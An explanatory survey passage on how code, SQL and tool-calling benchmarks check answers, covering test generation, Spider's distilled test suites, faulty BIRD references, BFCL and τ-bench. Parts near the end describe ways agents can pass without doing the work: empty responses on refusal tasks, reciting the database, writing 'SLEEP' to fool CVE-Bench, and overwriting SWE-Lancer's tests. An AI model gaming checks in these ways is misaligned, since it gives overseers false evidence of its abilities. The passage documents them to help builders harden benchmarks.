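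Running hundreds of tests on every answer takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would work almost as well. They compared several rules for choosing which tests to keep. GPT-4 scored 76.2% on the full set, so a higher score on a smaller set meant that the smaller set missed errors. One rule kept just enough tests to run every branch of the reference answer that the full set runs, and GPT-4 scored 86.0%. Another kept enough tests to expose small faults that a tool had planted in the reference answer, and GPT-4 scored 82.9%. The best single rule kept enough tests to catch all the known wrong programs from other models, and GPT-4 scored 78.7% with 13.8 tests per problem. Combining the rules gave 78.0% with 16.1 tests per problem.

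A few well-chosen tests can therefore catch nearly as many wrong programs as several hundred. But the best way of choosing them relied on a collection of real wrong programs, so the results depend on whose mistakes the collection contains.

### Human mistakes that generated tests miss

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that tests generated by language models are biased towards the kinds of mistakes that models make. In a preliminary experiment, they took models' programs that had passed the machine-generated tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

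The same study found that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed faults in human programs much more often than faults in model programs. When the errors were mapped by similarity, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were spread widely. Models seem to miss some of the same cases, so a model that overlooks an unusual case when solving a problem may also overlook it when writing the tests.

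To measure this on a larger scale, they collected 1,840 recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. For each problem, they gathered an average of 36.66 human submissions that the site had rejected for giving wrong answers or running too long. They measured the quality of the tests in two ways. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong submissions that the tests reject. *Verifier accuracy*, which is stricter, is the share of problems for which the tests reject every known wrong submission.

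When asked to write tests with both inputs and expected results, models produced many invalid ones. The remaining tests often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every wrong submission for fewer than 10% of the problems. On AtCoder problems with published official tests, models' solutions also did much better on tests the models wrote themselves than on the official ones.

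It works better to generate only the inputs and let a correct program supply the results, as EvalPlus does. But adding more random inputs soon stops helping, because similar inputs tend to catch the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues describe this with an approximate formula. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, n the number of tests, and ρ the average correlation between tests, which is 0 if they catch mistakes independently and 1 if they all catch the same ones. The tests are then worth only about m independent ones:

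m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ), detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose each test has a probability p of 0.2 of catching a wrong program, and the correlation ρ between tests is 0.1. Fifty tests are then equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and catch about 85% of wrong programs. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9 and catch 89%. The equivalent number of independent tests, m, never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 here, so the detection rate stays below 89.3% however many tests are added. Fifty independent tests would catch almost all wrong programs. In experiments on the contest problems, the detection rate levelled off in much the same way.

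In SAGA, Ma and colleagues' remedy, the model analyzes ten correct human solutions to each problem to identify the limits and special cases they handle. It also compares pairs of submissions by the same contestant, a wrong one and the corrected one that followed, to find inputs on which the two behave differently. It then writes small scripts that generate test inputs, along with code to check that the inputs obey the rules of the problem. A correct program supplies the expected results.

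They compared the methods on 270 problems from contests since June 2024, with about 41 wrong human submissions per problem. Each method used 50 tests per problem and the same language model:

| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA with correct human solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
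| SAGA with wrong submissions and their corrections only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| Full SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

EvalPlus did worse than random inputs here, but HumanEval+ does not necessarily miss 29% of errors. It has many more than 50 tests per problem, and its short functions are much simpler than contest problems, where a fault may appear only on a very large input.

SAGA learns from wrong human submissions and is then evaluated on catching wrong human submissions, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, the version given only correct solutions still detected 88.00%, so most of the gain does not depend on having the mistakes in advance.

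The earlier generated tests missed errors by models as well as by humans. This matters because, if models make a narrower range of errors than humans, tests that catch only that range might be good enough for a benchmark of models. The best evidence is the LeetCode experiment, in which models wrote the programs that wrongly passed. Ma and colleagues also used SAGA to write new tests for 101 AtCoder problems that LiveCodeBench also covers. With the new tests, models' average pass@1 fell by 9.56% of its previous value, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. This effect is smaller than the gap in detecting human errors.

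Even with SAGA, about two thirds of the problems had at least one known wrong submission that passed every test. The method also needs human solutions. Contest sites have thousands of these, but newly written problems, like HumanEval's in 2021, have none.

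## Spider: database queries compared as text, by one run and by many runs

HumanEval's functions take small inputs, such as a number or a list, so adding a test is easy. A database query takes a whole database as its input, and most query benchmarks come with only one database for each question. Spider, one of the most widely used, at first compared the text of the queries instead of running them.

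The task, text-to-SQL, is to turn a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A database consists of tables, and a query picks out rows and columns from them. For a table called `people`, the question "Who is older than 30?" becomes `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 30`. The `SELECT` clause names the column to return, and the `WHERE` clause sets a condition that each returned row must meet.

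Eleven computer science students wrote *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) by hand in about 1,000 hours. It has 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries on 200 databases. A second student checked each query, native English speakers corrected the questions, and the most experienced student did a final review. The writers tried to avoid vague questions. For example, they would ask for the university class with the most students rather than the most popular class. The test databases do not appear in the training set, so a model can't succeed by memorising queries. The best model at the time matched 12.4% of the reference queries. Later studies mostly use the development set, which has 1,034 questions on 20 databases, because its reference queries are public.

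### Comparing queries clause by clause

Spider's original check, called exact set match, is a structure match in the terms used here. It parses the generated query and the reference query, splits them into clauses and treats the contents of each clause as a set, so `SELECT name, age` matches `SELECT age, name`. An answer passes only if all its clauses match those of the reference.

Two queries can have different clauses and still return the same rows. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give an example about document templates that no document uses. With the column names shortened, the reference is:

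`SELECT id FROM templates EXCEPT SELECT template FROM documents`

A model wrote:

`SELECT id FROM templates WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT template FROM documents)`

The reference query lists all the templates and subtracts the ones in use. The model's query keeps each template that isn't in use. Both return the same results as long as every template has its own id and every document refers to a template. Exact set match rejects the model's query because it has a `WHERE` clause where the reference has `EXCEPT`.

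The check can also accept wrong queries because it ignores values, so it treats `age > 30` and `age > 99` as the same condition. Yu and colleagues left values out because models of the time struggled even with the structure of a query, and because they expected users to supply the values themselves. Zhong and colleagues found that a bug in the official script also made it ignore join conditions, which specify which rows of two tables belong together.

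### A wrong query can return the right rows

An execution check runs both queries on the same database and compares the results. It would accept both of the template queries above, but its verdict depends on which rows the database contains. Suppose the `people` table looks like this:

| name | age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 24 |
| Ben | 35 |
| Cleo | 41 |

The reference query, with `age > 30`, returns Ben and Cleo. If a model writes `age >= 30`, its query also returns Ben and Cleo, so it passes. If the table also had a row for Dan, who is 30, the reference would still return only Ben and Cleo, but the model's query would return Dan as well and fail.

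Yu and colleagues warned in 2018 that two different queries might return the same result by coincidence, for instance if both return nothing. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports one such case, in which a model's query left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes repeated values, but passed because the benchmark's database had no repeats.

### How to distil a test suite

Zhong and colleagues proposed running each pair of queries on many databases, chosen so that small mistakes change the result. They call this collection a distilled test suite and build it from the reference query alone, before seeing any model's answers.

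The first step is to make altered copies of each reference query, 94 on average. The program may replace a number with a random one or change it by 1, alter a piece of text, swap one comparison sign or column for another, or delete part of the query. Each copy contains only one change because two can cancel out. For example, changing both the sign and the number in `age > 30` to get `age >= 31` leaves the meaning the same for whole numbers.

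The program then generates 1,000 random databases for each layout of tables and columns. When one table refers to another, the program fills the referenced table first. For example, if people have a home state, it generates the states and then assigns one to each person. It draws numbers from a range of about 18 quintillion values, so a random age would almost never be exactly 30. To make useful values more likely, it mixes in the constants from the reference query and close variants of them.

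Finally, it goes through the databases one by one and keeps one only if it exposes an altered query that no database kept so far exposes. The table below shows how this could work for `age > 30` with three altered queries and four small databases. "Differs" means that the altered query returns different rows from the reference.

| Ages in the database | `age >= 30` | `age > 31` | No condition | Kept? |
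|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 35, 41 | same | same | differs | yes |
| 24, 30, 35 | differs | same | differs | yes |
| 30, 52 | differs | same | differs | no |
| 31, 60 | same | differs | same | yes |

The program drops the third database because it exposes nothing new. The second makes the first unnecessary, but the program never goes back to remove the first, so the suite may be larger than it needs to be.

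On Spider's development set, this left an average of 42 databases per query. Generating and choosing them took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the reference queries took 75 minutes on one processor with the full collection, compared with 1.2 minutes with the original databases. On the original databases, 5% of the altered queries returned the same results as the reference queries. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1% still did, and most of those meant the same as the reference.

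The test suite can still miss some real differences. For example, one query counts the dogs younger than the average age, and changing `<` to `<=` affects the result only if some dog is exactly the average age. The suite also covers only mistakes that resemble small changes to the reference query, so it could miss more unusual ones. However, when Zhong and colleagues examined 100 random answers that had passed the suite but failed exact set match, all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

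Random databases can also be unrealistic. In a table of basketball results, a column that records whether team A won should agree with the scores. A random database may record a win for the team with fewer points, and two queries that return the same answer on every real set of results would then return different answers.

### How often the older checks were wrong

Zhong and colleagues used the test suites to measure how often the older checks misjudged answers from 21 systems. They first fixed the mistake in the official script, and they ignored wrong constants to make the comparison fair. The percentages are shares of all answers.

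| Check | Error | Average | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | False rejection | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Exact set match | False acceptance | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Run on the original database | False acceptance | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The rate among wrong answers alone (b in the earlier formula) is higher. If a system is right 60% of the time and false acceptances make up 6.5% of its answers, the check passes about 16% of its wrong answers. Errors were also more common on difficult questions. For the hardest group, running queries on the original database produced an average of 11.0% false acceptances.

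Although the single run made more errors than exact set match, it ranked the systems better. It scored 0.98, and the repaired exact set match 0.91, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the test suites and 0 means no relation. This is probably because the single run overrated all the systems by similar amounts, while exact set match penalised some much more than others. Exact set match underrated one of the best systems by 8 points and placed five weaker ones above it. The official exact set match script, which had a bug, scored only 0.40, so the bug distorted the ranking far more than the choice of method did. Spider's maintainers made test suites the official check in November 2020.

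Comparing text can cause larger errors with newer models. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested models on translating requests about Java programs into CPGQL, a language for searching a program's structure and the flow of data through it. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries directly, 26.7% were identical to the reference and 43.3% returned the same results. Requiring an exact match would have rejected 10 of the 26 queries that returned the right results.

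The experiment had only 20 tasks, with three attempts at each. The attempts used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the 60 answers provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones would. Each query also ran on only one program, so some results may have matched by coincidence. The gap of 16.6 points isn't directly comparable with Spider's 2.6%, because CPGQL is a different language and exact match is stricter than comparing clauses. The figures also likely differ because the older Spider systems trained on queries by the same students who wrote the references, and so learned their style.

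### Running a query cannot repair a wrong reference

An execution check tests whether an answer agrees with the reference, but the reference may be wrong. Suppose the student who wrote the reference for "Who is older than 30?" had typed `age >= 30` by mistake. A model that correctly writes `age > 30` still passes on the table of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Once Dan, who is 30, is added to the table, the correct query fails, while any model that repeats the student's mistake passes. Adding databases makes the comparison stricter, so it can cause a correct answer to fail when the reference is wrong.

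*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models' answers to BIRD, a newer hand-made benchmark that checks each query on one database. It uses symbolic execution to search for table contents that make the reference query and a model's query return different results, rather than preparing databases in advance. The search covers only tables with up to five rows. *SpotIt* then runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm the difference.

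The method found that 207 answers from CSC-32B, the best of ten systems on BIRD's own check, differed from the reference. This lowered the system's score from 71.3% to 57.8% and its rank from first to fourth. But when Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these answers, only 26% were wrong. In another 10%, the question had more than one reasonable meaning, and in most of the others the reference was wrong. For 36 questions, all ten systems had passed BIRD's check with answers that the new method found to differ from the reference. The reference was wrong for 31 of these questions, and the models were wrong for only 2.

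One of the faulty reference queries is meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. It should exclude two normal readings, written `-` and `+-`, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQL treats the standalone string `'+-'` as false, so the query excludes only the first reading. On BIRD's database, it happens to return the same date of birth as a correct query.

### How many references are wrong

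Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 263 of 498 tasks (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. They also found faults in 76 of the 121 available tasks (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, part of a harder successor to Spider. XLANG Lab, which runs that benchmark, has published only a few of its reference queries. In the audit, a language model with access to the databases flagged suspicious tasks, and people decided which were faulty. They confirmed faults in 228 of the 274 tasks flagged in Mini-Dev, then looked for similar errors and added others from an earlier audit.

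Many of the mistakes came from misunderstanding the data or the subject. One reference query for pupils in grades 1 to 12 uses a column that also includes kindergarten. Another passes latitude and longitude to a mapping function in the wrong order. In a simpler example from *NL2SQLBench* (2026), a BIRD reference query returns a card's id number instead of its name.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as faults, as well as errors in the background notes that come with BIRD's questions. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), the fully corrected Mini-Dev changes 26.5% of the reference queries, while a version that leaves the questions and notes as they were changes 16.1%. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of the 1,534 tasks (27%) in BIRD's full development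 set.

Estimates for Spider's development set vary even more. *R^3* (2024) puts the share of wrong references at 4.5%, but counts only those found in an analysis of 151 examples. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 faulty tasks, or 24%. Its system had failed 183 of these and passed 62. An audit of failures alone will miss cases where a model's query and the reference contain the same mistake.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked all 1,034 tasks automatically. Four language models write a query for each question, and a program weighs their disagreements with the reference, taking into account how reliable each model tends to be on each kind of query. It flagged 31.4% of Spider's tasks as faulty. On 200 tasks that people had also checked, it caught 93% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated share of faulty tasks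 of (0.314 − 0.09) / (0.93 − 0.09), or about 27%, with a margin of roughly 6 points either way.

The same method gives 37% for BIRD, even after its maintainers revised the development set in November 2025. Zhou and colleagues had found 68 errors by hand in a random sample of 200 tasks from the older version, and the revision left 47 of those errors unchanged. Such judgments are hard for people too. Two doctoral students who independently reviewed 298 BIRD tasks initially agreed on only 86%.

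Some references are only one of several acceptable answers. If a question asks for the youngest student and two are equally young, one query may return both and another only one. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found that such ties could affect 22.6% of the queries in Spider's development set. They also reviewed the questions that two leading systems had failed. Reviewers accepted 87% of the answers from a system based on GPT-4, but rejected 33% of the references for the same questions. The review left out the questions on which the system and the reference agreed, so it doesn't show that the system was better than the references overall.

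### What wrong references do to rankings

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random tasks from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 systems. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% of their original value. Two systems fell nine places, and one rose nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In five of the tasks it gained, the annotator had forgotten `DISTINCT` when counting, so the benchmark had marked CHESS's correct queries wrong. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators in two tasks and lost credit for them after the correction.

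With 100 tasks, each answer is worth a full point, so close systems can easily swap places. The sample doesn't seem unusual, though. The ranking on the original 100 tasks correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32 with the ranking after the corrections. Some of the change also came from clearer questions, which gave the systems a different task to solve.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that faulty references could account for any gap of less than 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD's development set. By that standard, the top system is indistinguishable from the next 20. The limit is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every correction changes the gap by the largest possible amount.

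Jin and Zhu also measured how much coincidental matches affected the ranking. In six of their 100 tasks, they had added rows to the database because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. The corrected rankings with and without those rows were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.95. For these systems, faults in the references and questions distorted the ranking much more than wrong queries that passed by luck.

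## Function calls in the Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench

Spider's queries only read a database, so a checker can judge them by the rows they return. An agent with tools can also change things, for example by cancelling an order, so a checker may need to look at what a call changed as well as what it returned.

A tool call is a function's name with values for its arguments. The benchmark gives the model a description of each function, including each argument's type and whether it is required. The model writes the call, and ordinary software runs it. One example comes from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard for the UK government's evaluation software. A user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The model has a function for such probabilities, and the reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20,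 k=5, p=0.6)`.

The call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` is equally correct. Exactly five sixes in 20 rolls means exactly 15 rolls that aren't sixes, and each roll has a 40% chance of not being a six, so the probability is the same, about 0.13%. A checker that compares arguments would reject this call, while one that runs both calls should accept it. However, this task requires the results to match exactly, so a rounding difference in the last decimal place could still cause a false rejection.

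### One request, four checkers

Most equivalent calls differ in more ordinary ways. A model can leave out an argument because the default is right, or write a date or place in another format that the tool understands. It can make two unrelated bookings in either order, or look something up before acting.

Suppose a user wants a table for four on 5 March 2027 in the name of Lee, and the reference answer is `book_table(name="Lee", people=4, date="2027-03-05")`. The function accepts several date formats and has an optional argument, `area`, which defaults to `"indoors"`. It returns "Booking confirmed" after any successful booking. In the table below, "returned values" is an execution check that compares everything the model's calls return with what the reference call returns. The final-state check compares the restaurant's list of bookings after the model's calls with the list after the reference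 call.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Structure match | Returned values | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same arguments in another order | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Writes the date as `"5 March 2027"` | fail | depends on the allowed values | pass | pass |
| Adds `area="indoors"` | fail | depends on the allowed values | pass | pass |
| Looks up free tables, then books | fail | fail | fail | pass |
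| Books for five people | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Only the final-state check judges all five answers correctly. Comparing returned values wrongly rejects the harmless lookup and wrongly accepts the booking for five, because the tool confirms both bookings in the same words. The structure match can handle the date and the default value only if the builders anticipated these alternatives.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

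The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is the most widely used test of tool calls. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe building it from functions and requests that experts curated or users contributed. They developed a way to check the structure of a call without running the function, so the test can cover thousands of functions.

*bfcl guide*, an unofficial guide to the benchmark, explains the rules for checking a call. The function's name must match, although a dot may become an underscore because some companies' interfaces rename functions that way. The call must include every required argument and only arguments listed in the function's description. A whole number is accepted in place of a decimal, and text values match if they differ only in spaces or common punctuation. *ChatGLM* (2024) adds that the checker compares calls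 with a set of possible answers, so one argument can have several acceptable values.

These allowances prevent many false rejections but can introduce false acceptances. For example, a checker that ignores full stops inside text will treat `"1.5"` and `"15"` as the same value. The guide also warns about calls with the right structure but a wrong value, such as a city name in the wrong country. Checking against the list of allowed values should catch most of these errors, but not those where the tool matches an allowed name to a different city from the one the user meant.

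The first version of the Berkeley leaderboard was released in 2024 and had about 2,000 tasks. The checker compared the structure of some calls, and ran others and inspected the result. Other tasks tested whether the model could recognise that no available function suited the request. Version 2 added functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source developers.

Version 3 introduced multi-turn conversations with simulated systems, such as a travel-booking service. *LoopTool* (2025) explains that the checker examines the system's state at the end of each turn, after all the calls have run. Lookups don't change that state, so the benchmark also checks that the model obtained the results of all the necessary calls. Extra lookups don't count against the model. Version 4, which the *Gorilla* repository on GitHub dates to July 2025, added web search, memory and tests of models' sensitivity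 to format changes.

Models do better on single calls than on conversations. In the leaderboard's April 2026 update, GLM-4.6 scored 87.6% on the older structure-matched tasks, 80.9% on the contributed ones and 68.0% on conversations, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. Conversations give a model more chances to fail, since a single bad call can make the final state wrong. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the final-state check is stricter about each call.

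### Comparing structure scores with execution scores

Researchers scored the same HumanEval and Spider answers in several ways, but the Berkeley leaderboard's published scores for structure matching and execution come from separate sets of tasks. *ChatGLM* reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 59.25% on the structure-matched tasks and 70.01% on the executed ones. Some of the gap could come from structure matching rejecting correct answers, but the executed tasks may simply have been easier.

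A comparison between two models has the same problem. In *Granite Code Models* (2024), Granite 8B Code Instruct beat CodeLlama 7B Instruct by 22% on the structure-matched tasks and by 14% on the executed ones. Structure matching may have penalised CodeLlama for harmless differences in how it wrote its calls, much as Spider's clause comparison penalised some systems more than others. The larger gap could also be due to the difference in tasks.

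*ChatGLM* found that execution scores rose smoothly with model size while overall scores did not. This slightly favours execution as a measure, if larger models are expected to be better at calling functions. However, the overall score also included the tests of whether any function was suitable, so the type of checker was not the only difference between the two scores.

### Why the executed tasks disappeared

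The leaderboard no longer includes the executed categories. Release notes from July 2025, copied on SourceForge (2025), list their retirement but give no reason. They were most likely retired because they depended on outside services. According to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, users need at least four access keys to run the executed tasks that call such services, including ones for exchange rates, films and geographic coordinates.

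Live services make it hard to keep a benchmark fixed. Suppose a task asks how many euros 100 dollars will buy. If the builders stored the expected result in January, a correct call in July will return a different number and be marked wrong. They could run the reference call again alongside the model's call, but every evaluation would then need a working service, and a model tested in July would still get different data from one tested in January.

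Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such changes in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on that group by 28 percentage points. The researchers recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released. If a tool has to rely on an outside service, they advise builders to manage its usage limits, detect interruptions and stop the evaluation when one occurs.

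Builders can also simulate the services. *TinyLLM* (2025) describes StableToolBench, which does this to make results reproducible. Version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard uses simulated systems too, which its builders have to get right. The July 2025 release notes list fixes for a flight-booking function and missing airport routes, along with corrections to several reference answers.

Version 4 again uses a live service for one group of tasks, web search. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, these tasks use SerpAPI, a commercial service that users may replace with another. The same model can therefore receive different search results in two evaluations.

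### τ-bench and its simulated customers

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline instead of using live services. Each has a database, a written policy and a set of tools. The shop's database has 1,000 orders from 500 customers, and the airline's has 2,000 reservations on 300 flights. The agent can read and change the database only through the tools, which are Python functions that always have the same effect on the same data.

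A language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction hidden from the agent and can't see the agent's tool calls. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows a return or an exchange on the same order, but not both. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The right outcome is to return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, compared with $41.64 for the exchange.

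The reference answer for this task is a single call that returns the bottle. Longer tasks have a sequence of calls that change the database. The checker compares the database these calls produce with the one the agent leaves behind. It also searches the agent's messages for the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the agent must pass both. The agent can otherwise phrase its messages however it likes and look up whatever it needs.

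People designed τ-bench's tools and policies, and GPT-4 wrote code to generate the database entries. People then wrote 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, running an agent on each and revising the instruction until they were satisfied that it allowed only one outcome. Yao and colleagues chose a small set of careful tasks over a large set of rougher ones. A later benchmark, τc-Bench, generates customer-service tasks from sequences of tools.

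*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in lookups have little effect on τ-bench scores. It compared agents' attempts with reference attempts, counting calls that change the database separately from other calls. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on airline tasks, each additional difference in the number of changing calls lowered the odds of success by 96%, while each additional difference in the number of other calls lowered them by 19%. The paper treats this as evidence of where agents make their serious mistakes, but part of the gap arises because τ-bench checks the final database, which lookups can't change.

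τ²-bench, from 2025, kept the shop and airline and added a telecom company. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer in the telecom tasks also has tools, as in real technical support, where the agent may have to guide someone through a repair. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of whether models can write reliable checkers, lists τ²-bench checks on communication, the database and the agent's actions.

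### Pass^k: success every time

HumanEval's pass@k rewards a model if at least one of its k attempts works. A shop needs an agent that handles every customer correctly, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

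This is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all passed. If two of five attempts pass, one of the ten possible pairs contains two passes, so pass^2 is 0.1, while pass@2 is 0.7.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of passing all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. This suggests that it handled some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had had a 61.2% chance on every task, and 61.2% if it had always solved the same tasks and failed the others.

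The simulated customer also contributes to this inconsistency, because its replies vary. Suppose an instruction mentions "the credit card", but the customer has two cards and the target state records a payment with only one of them. If the simulated customer picks a card at random, a perfect agent passes half its attempts. Its pass^8 on that task is then 1/256, or about 0.4%. Unclear instructions therefore lower pass^k much more than the ordinary pass rate.

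### When an agent can pass by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that only returns empty responses passes all of them, so it scores 38% on the airline set, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%.

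The text check has a similar weakness. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required answer is text taken directly from the database, so an agent that recites the entire database will pass. An agent with no understanding of the request can reach 40% on the airline set by passing these tasks and the ones that need no changes.

FACET requires the checker for each of its tasks to fail an untouched environment. Applied to this benchmark, that test would have flagged every task that requires no changes. Deleting those tasks would leave the benchmark unable to test whether agents refuse forbidden requests, which is an important part of customer service. Builders could instead require evidence of a proper refusal, such as looking up the reservation and giving the right reason. They could also publish the do-nothing agent's score next to the others, since Zhu and colleagues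 recommend reporting simple baselines.

When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, much lower than an agent that took no action would score. GPT-4o presumably granted many requests that it should have refused.

The problem also affects τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026) tested the benchmark's checkers on 146 airline and banking tasks by running variations on each task's reference calls. On some tasks, the checker couldn't distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing. On one set of tasks, it caught an average of only 53% of the runs that were close to the reference but wrong.

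### Breaking a rule and still reaching the right state

The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before returning an item. If the agent returns Mei Davis's water bottle without asking, the database looks the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing score may be necessary for a successful conversation but not sufficient.

Other violations can be detected. The tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, and charging for the wrong number of bags changes the reservation. A final-state check can catch only violations that affect the data it compares, so checking a rule about confirmation would also require examining the conversation. Yao and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this, although its judgments would need checking.

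Many of the shop tasks hardly test whether agents follow the written policy. When the policy was removed, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because most of the shop's rules are close to common sense. The high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent can use the tools sensibly than that it can follow a company's rules.

An agent may also do what the user asked but add something the user didn't want. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for this with 201 tasks built from 47 templates. In one example, a user asks to move a meeting to 11am, and the agent shouldn't send new invitations to attendees from outside the company without permission. Checking only the meeting time would miss these invitations. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to also compare data that should stay the same, as τ-bench does by comparing the whole database. But this can't catch a message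 sent through a system that the database doesn't record.

### Tasks with several acceptable results

τ-bench gives the customer precise preferences, such as which card to use or which of two options to choose if only one is possible, so that only one final state would satisfy the customer. This keeps the comparison simple but leaves out many ordinary requests, such as one from a traveller who would be happy with either of two flights.

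Writing such precise instructions proved difficult. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each shop task and inspected the tasks with low success rates. They also examined 40 failed attempts by GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities, which they fixed. Cuadron and colleagues later reviewed every task and judged that 53 of the 115 shop instructions and 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. Examining only failures can miss such gaps, because the simulated customer may happen to choose the option in the reference answer.

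Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every state that a successful agent could reach. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, does this by accepting any of several kinds of attack, but each kind needs its own reliable test. One attack makes the database pause and measures the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This error overstated agents' performance by 32.5%.

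### The checklist by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on these and other faults. Its section on task validity covers the tools and the environment. For example, builders should state which software versions they use, prevent agents from reaching the answers, provide an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and investigate any agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. The section on outcome validity has separate questions for each kind of checker. For final states, the questions are whether the target covers all successful outcomes, whether the comparison includes things that should not change, and whether the state is complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to pass.

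The checklist's last section covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty, simple baselines and the likely effect of any faults the builders can't remove. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. The agent could therefore replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

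### τ-Bench Verified

Cuadron and colleagues also found incorrect reference answers in τ-bench. In one shop task, the reference answer exchanges an item for the same item, although the policy requires a different version of the product. In an airline task, the reference answer sends a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer doesn't want to do either. An agent that follows the policy fails both tasks.

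They estimate that such faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, so only about 32 points, or 16 tasks, separate it from the best achievable score.

For τ-Bench Verified, they corrected the reference answers and added missing details to the instructions. They then tested three models on both versions, averaging the scores over three runs:

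| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

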